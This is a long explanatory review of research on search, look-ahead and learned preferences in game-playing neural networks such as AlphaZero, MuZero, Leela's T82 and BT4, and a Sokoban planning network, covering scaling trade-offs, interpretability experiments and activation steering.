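Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training it takes to replace a given amount of search in Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using searches of 64 positions per move, and saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training. On the largest board, Jones then had saved versions play with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

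For every tenfold increase in training computation, a player could do with about fifteen times less computation per move and stay equally strong. Since the logarithm of 15 is about 1.18, players of equal strength lie roughly on this line:

log₁₀(computation per move) = constant − 1.18 · log₁₀(training computation)

Suppose a player needs 225 units of computation per move to reach a given level of play. With a hundred times as much training, it would need about one unit to reach the same level. More training can replace search only until the search covers a single position, which takes one forward pass of the network.

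Jones had expected a given amount of computation to help much less during play than during training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so evenly. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network across all positions. But a program is trained only once and searches at every move, so whether extra training or extra search takes less computation overall depends on how many games it will play.

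Jones's finding that a tenfold increase in training computation can replace about a fifteenfold increase in search comes from Hex on small boards, where the best players were on a par with perfect play. The ratio may be quite different in chess or Go. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found a similarly regular rise in AlphaZero's Elo with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but did not measure how much search the extra training could replace.

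Jones's result also shows that two Hex programs can be equally strong even if one searches extensively during the game and the other hardly searches at all. A high rating is therefore no evidence that a program weighs consequences as it plays.

### Where planning helps

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured separately how much search contributes during training and in play afterwards. The study trained MuZero, which searches inside a learned model, on eight tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and controlling simulated bodies. On the study's scale, an untrained policy scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%.

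| Where MuZero uses its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; training targets come from looking one step ahead | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search had therefore passed into the network by the end of training, and switching search off then lowered performance only slightly in most tasks. Search during play was still crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. This fits the large gaps in AlphaGo Zero's and Leela's ratings, and it means that the median of 90.3% is a poor guide to board games. The search used in training didn't have to be deep. Looking two steps ahead was enough to train a reasonable policy, even in Go and Sokoban.

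In every task except Go, Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents more simulations than they had used in training. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 percentage points below that of the normal agents. More search can reduce performance when it relies on a flawed model.

To test how much planning helps in new situations, the team trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on new ones. Searching in the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. Searching in the real game instead helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But scores still levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes directly, because the search relied on a policy and values learned on the original mazes.

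Another experiment showed that the search depended heavily on the policy network. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which examines all moves evenly and ignores the policy's probabilities. Performance fell sharply, even when the search used the real game instead of the learned model. Sokoban has five possible actions, so a five-step search of this kind tries each action once and picks the one with the highest value. It did much worse than the policy network alone. The team attributes this to less accurate value estimates for actions that the policy rarely chooses.

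Leela's networks give the opposite result. They play better when they try every move and choose the one with the highest value. Self-play in chess has probably trained the value network on enough bad moves to evaluate them well. How far a search can stray from the moves the policy rates highly seems to depend on what training covered.

### MuZero's model of moves it would not make

MuZero's learned model is a further source of error. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the model in three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. From each sampled situation, the study tried every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in the pole task, and compared the reward the model predicted with the actual reward. The error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose.

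MuZero learns its model from its own play, so it has little data on lines it rarely plays, and this limits how much planning can improve its play. In two of the three tasks, the model early in training inaccurately evaluated the better policies that the same agent would later learn. A deeper search won't find a good plan if the model gives that plan a low value.

To test the model by itself, He and colleagues removed the policy network's guidance from the search and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. The search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout, and did much worse in the pole task than a search that used the real dynamics. Restoring the guidance helped, partly because it kept the search to sequences of actions that the model predicted well. Even with the guidance, planning beat the policy network alone in only two of the three tasks.

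None of these tasks is a board game. AlphaZero and Leela also search with the real rules, so their search always has the correct position after a move, though they can still evaluate that position wrongly. The finding is more serious for MuZero, because its planning is least reliable for actions it would not normally take, and it would have to consider those actions to break a habit.

### Training Leela to play without search

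Leela's policy network learned to copy a search, which is not quite the same as learning to win without one. Miłosz and colleagues point out that the search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that won't search afterwards. They also point out that the training positions came from games between players that did search, while a weaker player without search gets into different positions.

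They therefore took the BT4 network and trained it further by self-play with no search at all, for 2,000 steps. The update depends on how much a move changes the expected result:

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Here v runs from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The player's expected score before the move is v(s), and the opponent's expected score after it is v(s′). If v(s) is 0.50 and v(s′) is 0.40, A is 0.10, and training makes the move more probable. Training therefore uses the expected result to adjust the move probabilities without a search.

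This kind of training can narrow the network's play, as happened in AlphaGo. Without a safeguard, the network put 99.9% of its probability on a single opening line of four moves (two by each side). Miłosz and colleagues prevented this by penalizing the network for dropping moves that the original network rated as promising.

With the penalty, the network solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and 81% of mates in four, up from 77%. Its rating rose by about 12 points, with a margin of error of 8. Of the eight self-play variants, the one that solved the most puzzles gained no strength, while the strongest gained 17 points. That gain is probably an overestimate, because the team tried many settings and trained each only once.

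For comparison, the team trained the same network on puzzle solutions alone, again for 2,000 steps. It solved 96.8% of the unseen test puzzles, but its rating fell by 258 Elo. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169 and lost 730. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the decline to the training positions, which came from a puzzle collection rather than the network's own games. Because the training made the network better at finding tactics in positions that contained them but worse at chess overall, a high puzzle score is weak evidence of skill at winning games.

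The self-play training mostly reordered moves that the network already ranked highly. The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of the puzzle positions, and in 71% of those the right move was its second choice. The training corrected about 41% of the errors where the original network had given the right move a probability above 30%, but none of the 390 where it had given that move less than 5%. One puzzle that the network solved only after this training begins with a queen sacrifice that forces mate in three. The original network's value head had rated the sacrifice as a certain win, but its policy head had ranked it third.

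## Does the network look ahead internally?

Without search, AlphaZero's policy network can only look ahead within a single forward pass. It might choose good moves purely by recognising features of the current position, or it might also work out some of what comes next. To find out which, researchers study the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the network turns a position into a move.

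### The case for pattern recognition

On one view, the network is a large collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each responds to something visible in the current position and raises or lowers the probability of certain moves. For example, a network could learn that a knight move attacking two pieces at once, called a fork, is usually good, without the network representing the capture that follows. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They add that the design of these networks may favour heuristics, because each layer adds its output to a running total, and earlier studies found that networks built this way tend to combine the results of many short calculations. Sandmann and colleagues mention similar evidence from arithmetic, where networks can get answers from a set of heuristics instead of a general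 method.

AlphaZero's network contains a lot of knowledge about the current position. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested for this knowledge with probes. A probe is a small statistical model trained to predict a fact about the position, such as whether a player still has both bishops, from the network's activations. If it succeeds in positions it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that fact in an easily readable form. The team took concepts such as king safety and mobility from Stockfish's evaluation function and added 116 of its own.

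The probes predicted many of these concepts more accurately from the activations than from the network's raw input, so the network had partly calculated them. Many concepts appeared at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. The network's value estimates at first depended mainly on which pieces each side had, and king safety and mobility only became important later.

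A network that used only such concepts would be playing by intuition. But McGrath and colleagues warn that their probes measure correlation, so a concept may be present in the activations without affecting the move. They also didn't probe for future moves, so their results don't show whether the network looks ahead.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people don't already have, using both AlphaZero's network and its search. They took the line of play that the search preferred and compared it with lines it had rejected. Then they looked for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfied

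v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every depth t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activations in the position t moves down the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is those at the same depth in a rejected line. The direction v then represents a quality that the preferred line has more of throughout. The method also covers qualities that the preferred line has less of, by reversing the inequality.

The team tried to teach each direction to an earlier version of AlphaZero by training it on example positions, and this test eliminated 97.6% of them. They then checked the rest for novelty against human games and removed 27.1% of those. Four top grandmasters studied positions illustrating the remaining concepts, and all four became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in such positions.

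These concepts can underlie long plans. In one position, most players would continue their attack on the king's side, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. But the look-ahead in this method comes from the search, which plays out each line while the network evaluates the resulting positions one at a time. A network could recognise a promising arrangement of pieces once it is on the board and still have no information about it several moves earlier.

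### Finding puzzles that require look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues looked directly for future moves inside T82, the Leela network whose policy alone rates 2,292. They switched off the search and adapted the network to work from the current position without earlier ones. They didn't expect it to look ahead in every position, so they chose positions that would be hard to play well without looking ahead.

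They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning first move and a recorded best line for both sides. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's second. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

- A much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- T82 gave each of those moves at least 50%.
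- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which means the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

In one of them, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The reason to play the knight move is the rook move two turns later. A player who only counted pieces would reject the knight move, since it loses a knight for nothing.

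### Changing one square at a time

T82 keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. This allows researchers to tamper with the information at a single square and see what happens to the move. The technique, called activation patching, works like this:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the right move.
2. Change one detail of the position so that the move no longer works, and run the network on the altered position.
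3. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace one square's activations with those from the altered position. Then let the pass continue.

If the probability of the right move falls, that square held information the network needed at that layer. In the example, the altered square is h6, on the file the rook attacks from h4.

Jenner and colleagues wanted alterations that matter for subtle reasons, so they required each one to push T82's probability for the right move below 10% while hardly changing the small network's output. A crude alteration, such as one that lets a pawn capture the knight where it lands, would usually have affected both networks.

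They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. In the early layers of the example, patching h6 had the largest effect, which is unsurprising because the two positions differ only there. In the last layers, patching g6 mattered most, because T82 computes a move's probability from the squares where it starts and ends. In the middle layers, patching h4 mattered most, the square where the rook would land two moves later.

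The same pattern held on average across all the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the team patched the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

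Patching alone doesn't rule out a heuristic. Perhaps h4 is just an important square for attacking this king, and the network has learned to examine squares like it. Jenner and colleagues therefore traced where the information on h4 goes and examined what it contains.

### From the third move back to the first

A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that controls how much information one square receives from the other. T82 has 360 heads, each with 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights.

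When the team patched the heads one at a time, one head in the twelfth layer had a much larger effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In the example, this would carry information about the rook's arrival on h4 to g6, where the network needs it to choose the knight move.

The team then set that weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. Removing one attention weight can therefore change the move, even though the network uses about 1.5 million of them in a pass.

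Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. The team found 78 heads whose weights match how a particular piece moves: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with more than three moves, the team blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of the square where it would land. If a rook would land on h4, for example, this would hide which squares it would attack from there. The log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

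This result is hard to explain if the network only recognises that h4 is important. The network uses the movement rules of a piece that isn't on the square yet, and its current choice of move depends on the outcome.

### Reading the third move

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. The probe receives the first move's landing square, f, and gives every square y a score:

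score(y) = hᵧᵀ M h_f

Here hᵧ and h_f are the activations at the two squares, and M is a table of numbers learned from 70% of the puzzles. The probe predicts the square with the highest score. On the other 30%, it was right 92% of the time using activations from after the twelfth layer. A probe trained the same way on an untrained copy of the network was right 15% of the time, so most of the first probe's accuracy depends on what the network learned in training.

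The choice of puzzles made this accuracy possible, because T82 solves all of them and the opponent's reply is nearly forced. A quiet position with several reasonable replies would have no single third move for a probe to predict.

The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were generally weaker in the other 17%. In those puzzles, zeroing the single weight in the twelfth-layer head did less damage than zeroing all the others, the reverse of the overall result. The head may be specialised for sacrifices. The selection also excludes any puzzle that the network solves internally and then gets wrong, a case that Sandmann and colleagues study.

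T82 may have learned to look ahead by training on the results of a search. An earlier network played its training games using MCTS, and a network can predict the outcome of a search more easily if it can do some of the calculation itself. The look-ahead is still real, but we can't tell from T82 whether reward alone would have produced it.

Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle. They don't claim that T82 compares several lines, and they don't have a full account of how the look-ahead works.

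### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same network with longer puzzles. Patching the landing square of the fifth move, the player's third, changed the network's choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe could decode that move only slightly better from T82 than from an untrained network. "Seven moves ahead", meaning the player's fourth move, is therefore the limit of what T82 represents.

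The network seems to use some of the same components for moves at different distances ahead. The head that carries information from the third move back to the first also carries some from the fifth and a little from the seventh. It responds most strongly when the opponent captures on the square the player just moved to and the player then moves to a different square. This pattern can begin on the first move or later in the line. The head is also more important when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active when it doesn't.

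This could be evidence for either view. The component works at several distances, so it looks like part of a general procedure for following a line. But it depends so much on captures and checkmates that it also looks like a learned pattern, even if the pattern includes future moves. Cruz doesn't claim to know whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

Patching the landing squares of the opponent's moves, the second and fourth in the sequence, had no significant direct effect when those squares differed from the player's, although probes could decode both moves from the activations. This is also puzzling because a planner has to take the opponent's replies into account. T82 may do so in a way that patching single squares doesn't detect.

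Cruz then looked for positions in which T82 gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. The replies and follow-ups also had to be clear, and the important squares had to differ. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely.

So T82 represents the continuation of more than one candidate move, and each continuation affects the final choice. It's less clear that the network compares them. Move probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that makes B less attractive raises A's probability, even if the network evaluated the two lines separately. The twelfth-layer head fits this simpler explanation, because when both lines had the right capture pattern, it carried information back along each line without mixing them.

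### Tracing separate pathways

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* follows calculations through the whole of BT4, a newer Leela network. Single activations are hard to interpret because each is used in many calculations, so Lin and colleagues trained simpler substitutes for the network's layers. These substitutes break each calculation into a few "features" out of 16,384. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an opponent's rook defends this square".

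To build a pathway for a particular move, the team removes features one at a time and measures how the move's probability changes. It keeps the most influential features and connects those that affect one another. The team traced a mate with the same two moves as Jenner's example, a knight to g6 and then a rook to h4. It found features for a rook attack active on h4. Later features carried that information back to g6, where the pathway also represented the enemy pawn that could take the knight.

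Depending on the layer, the substitutes may leave up to about 40% of the variation in the original outputs unexplained. The team checked some of its interpretations by changing features and observing the result, which makes those case studies more convincing than the pathways alone.

In one of these cases, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. When the team copied the feature for a rook's defence onto h7, as though a black rook protected the pawn, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%. The network's output therefore depends partly on whether the opponent could recapture. But removing White's pawn from g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the probability to 91.7%. A search that tried every legal move would find the mate with or without that pawn.

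Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for the network's top two moves in many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 7.05%, falling to 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move and rising to 8.39% when the two were close. Features also affected other features in their own pathway far more than they affected features in the other pathway.

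BT4 therefore works on its candidate moves largely in parallel. Its design encourages this because the network scores each move from its starting and ending squares. Neither Cruz's experiment nor the overlap figures show whether the network compares the moves in any way beyond turning their scores into probabilities.

Without search, BT4 solves 99.6% of mates in one, 89.0% of mates in three and 70.7% of mates in five. The decline suggests that its method, whatever it is, has a limited reach. A network that relied on patterns might also do worse on longer mates, so the decline doesn't show whether BT4 looks ahead or relies on patterns.

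### Sokoban agents that learned to plan

Evidence from Sokoban avoids the complication that Leela's networks learned from search. In this game, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) describes a network called DRC that learned the game from reward alone, with no search and no built-in model. The network gained 10 points for completing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and a small amount for each step.

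DRC differs from Leela's networks in ways that make planning easier. It runs its activations through the same three layers three times before each step and carries them over to the next. Its activations also form a grid that matches the board.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, call this network a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, the team trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes predicted both far better from the network's activations than from the board itself. Their predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

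The routes grew over successive passes, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network first formed a route that didn't work and then replaced it with a longer one that did. This suggests that the network evaluates routes, but the evidence is the weakest part of the case because it comes from examples rather than measurements.

The evidence that plans affect behaviour is much stronger. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as part of the plan. The player walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they changed. When the routes were for a box instead of the player, the change worked in 56% to 81% of attempts. Random changes of similar size worked in 4% to 34%.

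DRC also benefits from extra time, which a fixed network like T82 can't use. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the plan in the network's activations became more accurate. The network began to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training as it began to form plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) explains that the delay prevents greedy moves before the plan has settled. The trained network also creates such delays itself by making the player pace around before it starts pushing boxes.

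Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The network marks possible first steps next to boxes and targets.
2. Learned weights extend each route by a few squares per pass, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. A wall or other obstacle produces negative values, which spread back along the route and erase it. Another route can then take its place.
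4. If two routes lead a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The network stores these routes in 59 of its 96 memory channels. Erasing what those channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The team also used its account of the network to choose which weights to change, making those that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. DRC had trained only on 10×10 boards, but after this change it solved a 40×40 level.

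The Sokoban results show that training on reward can produce a network that plans, even without a search algorithm to imitate. It doesn't follow that the same happens in chess, where an opponent interferes with every plan and a line of play involves more than a path on a grid. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in a general setting.

### Look-ahead, search and having a goal

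Look-ahead requires only that information about a future move affects the present one. Search also requires the system to generate several possible lines, evaluate where they lead and choose between them. Having a goal, by the devaluation standard, requires the choice to depend on the outcome's current value.

| Finding | Look-ahead | Search | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess concepts in AlphaZero's network | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
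| Third move in T82 | Yes, in selected puzzles | Not tested | Not tested |
| Alternative lines in T82 | Yes | Partly | Not tested |
| Parallel pathways in BT4 | Yes, in case studies | Partly | Not tested |
| Plans in the Sokoban network | Yes | Yes, in a simple form | Disputable |

The Leela results count only partly as search. The network represents several lines of play, but nobody has shown it abandoning one line after finding a problem and trying another. The Sokoban network does this when negative values erase a blocked route. It also has a mechanism for choosing between routes that both work.

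Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the Sokoban network a mesa-optimiser, an AI safety term for a trained system that pursues goals of its own through internal reasoning. They argue that the network has both a planning process and a learned measure of value, which is the strength of the activations along each route. This measure differs from the training reward, which penalised every step, because the strength of a route doesn't depend on its length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that one connects the box to the target first. The team used this fact to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

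This is good evidence that a network can learn to plan for something slightly different from its reward. Whether that amounts to a goal depends on what would happen if the outcome lost its value. Bush and colleagues' network adapts its plans when walls appear or disappear during a level, so it responds to changes in what its actions lead to. But the interventions on its plans changed the route to a target, not the value of reaching it. The network's weights automatically extend routes from the targets. If the programmers decided that boxes should stay off the targets, those weights would presumably keep connecting the two until someone retrained them. The network would then adapt its routes but still push boxes onto the targets, which fits neither the psychologists' idea of a habit nor their idea of a goal.

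The Leela experiments are further from an answer, because they concern how future moves affect the network's choice, not why it favours a win. Lin and colleagues did find features in BT4 that tend to be active when the network predicts a very good or very bad result. Reversing these features and checking whether the network began to choose losing moves would be a first step towards a devaluation test. But the features are in the last of the network's 15 layers, after most of the computation that selects the move, so they may record its evaluation of the position without influencing its choice.

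## What happens when look-ahead and learned preferences disagree?

The original look-ahead experiments used only puzzles that the Leela network T82 gets right. Sandmann and colleagues ran the same network on puzzles it gets wrong. They found thousands in which an earlier layer favours the winning move but the final output favours another. Look-ahead still seems to work in these positions, but a learned preference for safer moves appears to outweigh it.

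### Reading a move from every layer

T82 has 15 layers, and normally only the last one feeds the policy head. To find out which move the network favours at an earlier stage, the team adapted a technique called the logit lens:

1. Run the network on a position up to a chosen layer.
2. Set the contributions of all later layers to zero, keeping only the steps that rescale the activations.
3. Feed the result for all 64 squares into the ordinary policy head, and read off a probability for every legal move.

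Some other versions of the lens train a small converter to make each layer's reading match the final output. The team did not train one because it would tend to hide the disagreements they wanted to find.

The policy head was trained to read only the last layer, so its output from earlier layers might be nonsense. To check, the team had the policies read from different layers play chess against each other. Ratings rose with every layer, from 351 for the input alone to 1,082 with the last four layers switched off, 1,670 with only the last one off, and 2,268 for the full network.

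Moves chosen from the early readings are weak, but they make some chess sense. In a puzzle that T82 solves with a knight sacrifice, the preference shifts across the readings from queen moves to captures, then to a check that loses the queen, then to an attacking rook move. The final output gives the sacrifice a probability of 87.5%.

### Forgotten puzzles

The team calls a puzzle "forgotten" if the right move is the most probable one at some earlier layer but not in the final output. In one example, Black can force checkmate in two, starting with a queen capture on f1 that gives check. The capture's probability is 60% just before the layer that contains the main look-ahead head, 88% just after it, 31% one layer later, and 6% in the final output. T82 gives the highest probability to retreating the queen to c8, which loses.

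In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. A puzzle involves a sacrifice if the player's material falls below its starting value at some point in the solution.

The team selected forgotten puzzles with much the same filters as the original look-ahead experiments. They also required T82 to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. The team compared the resulting 8,648 forgotten puzzles with 23,601 solved ones. Most of the forgotten solutions consist of checks and captures, and 45.6% end in checkmate. In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, T82 prefers a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

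In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, T82's value head gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move its policy head ranks first. But making this comparison means playing each move and running the network again on the new position. In the original position, the value head gives the player on average a 21.6% chance of winning, 42.1% of drawing and 36.3% of losing. After the right move, the chance of winning rises to 75.6%. The two heads therefore don't contradict each other within a single forward pass, because the value head mostly gives a high chance of winning only once the winning move has been played.

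Some of these puzzles are "forgotten" only in a weak sense. Early layers tend to rank captures and checks highly, and most solutions start with one, so an early reading can be right by luck. In the example, the capture on f1 already ranked first after the first layer, which is too early for the look-ahead researchers have found in this network. The right move still ranked first at the second-last layer in only 3,781 of the 8,648 puzzles. Other puzzles are near ties, such as one where T82 gives a queen sacrifice 36.0% and a pawn move 36.1%.

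### Does look-ahead fail in these puzzles?

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether T82's look-ahead breaks down in forgotten puzzles, which would be the simplest explanation. They repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on these puzzles and got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. The landing square of the player's second move again had an unusually large influence on the first move. A probe could identify the second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves.

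The team also cut the single attention weight that carries information from the later move's landing square back to the first move's. In the example, this lowered the final probability of the capture on f1 from 5.8% to 1.0%. So even the 5.8% that remained in the original output depended on look-ahead.

But this doesn't show that look-ahead put the right move first in the earlier layers. To examine that, the team took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was clearly active and the right move still ranked first at the second-last layer. Cutting the weight removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of them. Also cutting the corresponding weight in a second head raised this to 44.4%, while cutting other strong weights in the same two heads displaced the right move in only 7.5%. These figures are minimums, because the information can take other routes through the network. Even so,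 the right move stayed first without those two connections in more than half of the puzzles, and a simple preference for checks and captures might explain some of those cases.

### Steering against safe moves

The team then measured what kind of move each layer prefers. They used concepts from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine. For a concept c, such as the safety of the player's own king, a layer's preference is

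Σ π(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)]

The sum runs over the legal moves m, where π(m) is the probability the layer gives m, s is the current position, and s′ is the position after m. The result is how much the concept would change, on average, if the layer chose the move.

The team calculated this for 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games. Early and middle layers put more weight on creating threats and exposing the opponent's king. The last few layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

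To test whether this shift causes the errors, the team steered T82, meaning they changed its activations directly. Using only positions from ordinary games, they first found the change that would make the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations at the second-to-last layer in the opposite direction.

On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The steered network solved 519 puzzles that T82 had failed, but failed 129 that T82 had solved. With the same setting, it recovered 71.7% of the larger collection of forgotten puzzles, which the team had not used to choose the setting. Steering in random directions helped much less.

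Steering might work just by making checks and captures more likely, since 98.3% of the forgotten solutions start with a check, a capture or a sacrifice. The team compared 31 Stockfish concepts and found that concepts more closely tied to such moves tended to recover more puzzles. However, three of the four safety concepts worked better than this trend predicted. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better than predicted and helped only in the last layers.

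With steering, T82 also solved 34.4% of the puzzles it had not otherwise solved at any layer, so steering does more than uncover answers the network had already found. It makes the network more aggressive, which helps on puzzles because people select them for having one clearly winning move. The team measured the benefit on puzzles, not in whole games. A higher puzzle score doesn't necessarily mean stronger play. Miłosz and colleagues found this when they trained BT4, another Leela network, on puzzles alone and its rating fell.

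There is also reason to be cautious about the word "safety", because T82 may represent something that only partly overlaps with Stockfish's concepts. Those concepts are human inventions that describe a position one move ahead, and the team chose to group four of them under safety. Forgotten puzzles occur in four other Leela networks too, but the team ran its causal tests only on T82. It hasn't worked out in detail how the preference for safe moves operates. Much of the change seems to happen in the last layer's final calculation, since 63.4% of forgotten puzzles are still solved just before it, after the layer's attention step.

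### The training target and the full search

T82's policy head learned to predict the results of a search, so if that search had also favored quiet moves in these positions, T82 would only be doing what training rewarded. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings Leela had used to generate T82's training games. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move, which got the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles.

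The training target would therefore have pushed T82 towards the solution if these positions had come up in training, but they probably never did. The team concludes that the network learned a preference that works in ordinary games and applied it to unusual positions where it is wrong. On this account, the fault lies in how the network generalised from its training positions, not in the training target.

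The same search also corrects most of the errors during play. The table shows the share of forgotten puzzles in which Leela plays the right first move, by the number of positions it is allowed to search. The last column shows the results for an altered version of Leela that takes its policy from the second-to-last layer.

| Positions searched | Normal Leela | Policy from the second-last layer |
|---|---|---|
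| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Searching just eight positions recovers more than half of the lost moves, because the search evaluates the position after the sacrifice, which the value head usually rates as winning. When the value head rates that position too low, the search is unlikely to return to it. This explains most of the 49 puzzles in which the training search missed the solution.

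Leela's final layer adds about 600 Elo to the policy's strength in whole games, which are a fairer test of the layer than either set of puzzles. Forgotten puzzles are, by definition, those in which the final output is wrong, so the comparison in the last column favours earlier layers. The second-last layer's first choice is right only 76.7% of the time on the solved puzzles, but these favour the final layer because its output is right on all of them.

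### Near misses in BT4

BT4, which is larger than T82, makes a similar error when it ranks a pawn capture above mate in one on h7. Lin and colleagues call the capture more conservative, but it also gives check, so it isn't quiet in the way T82's mistaken moves are.

Lin and colleagues think BT4 gives too much weight to defence here. Deleting only the feature that represents White's pawn on g2 has almost the same effect as removing the pawn itself, raising the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 90.6%. It also weakens another feature linked to whether White's queen is protected, so the network may be treating the queen as safe where it stands, which would make moving it less urgent. Alternatively, the pawn capture may also win, in which case the plain reward doesn't favour the faster win.

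This error is rare. Miłosz and colleagues found that BT4 solved 99.94% of 20,000 mates in one. When BT4 erred on a broader set of puzzles, the right move was usually its second choice, and the wrong move often led by a small margin. Where further self-play training later corrected the error, the wrong move had led by a median of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 24 points where the error remained. BT4's value head also rated the positions with corrected errors as roughly even, although they contained a winning move.

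Miłosz and colleagues suggest that BT4 may demote winning moves in its last layers, as T82 does. The second-place finding is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because it concerns only the final output. A move can finish second there even if no earlier layer ranked it first.

### A habit or a sensible bet?

A preference for safe moves can be reasonable when a player can't calculate everything. Suppose a sacrifice wins with probability p and otherwise loses, while a quiet move has an expected score of q, counting a draw as half a point. The sacrifice has the higher expected score only if p is greater than q. If the quiet move leads to a draw, q is 0.5, so the player should decline any sacrifice with less than a 50% chance of winning.

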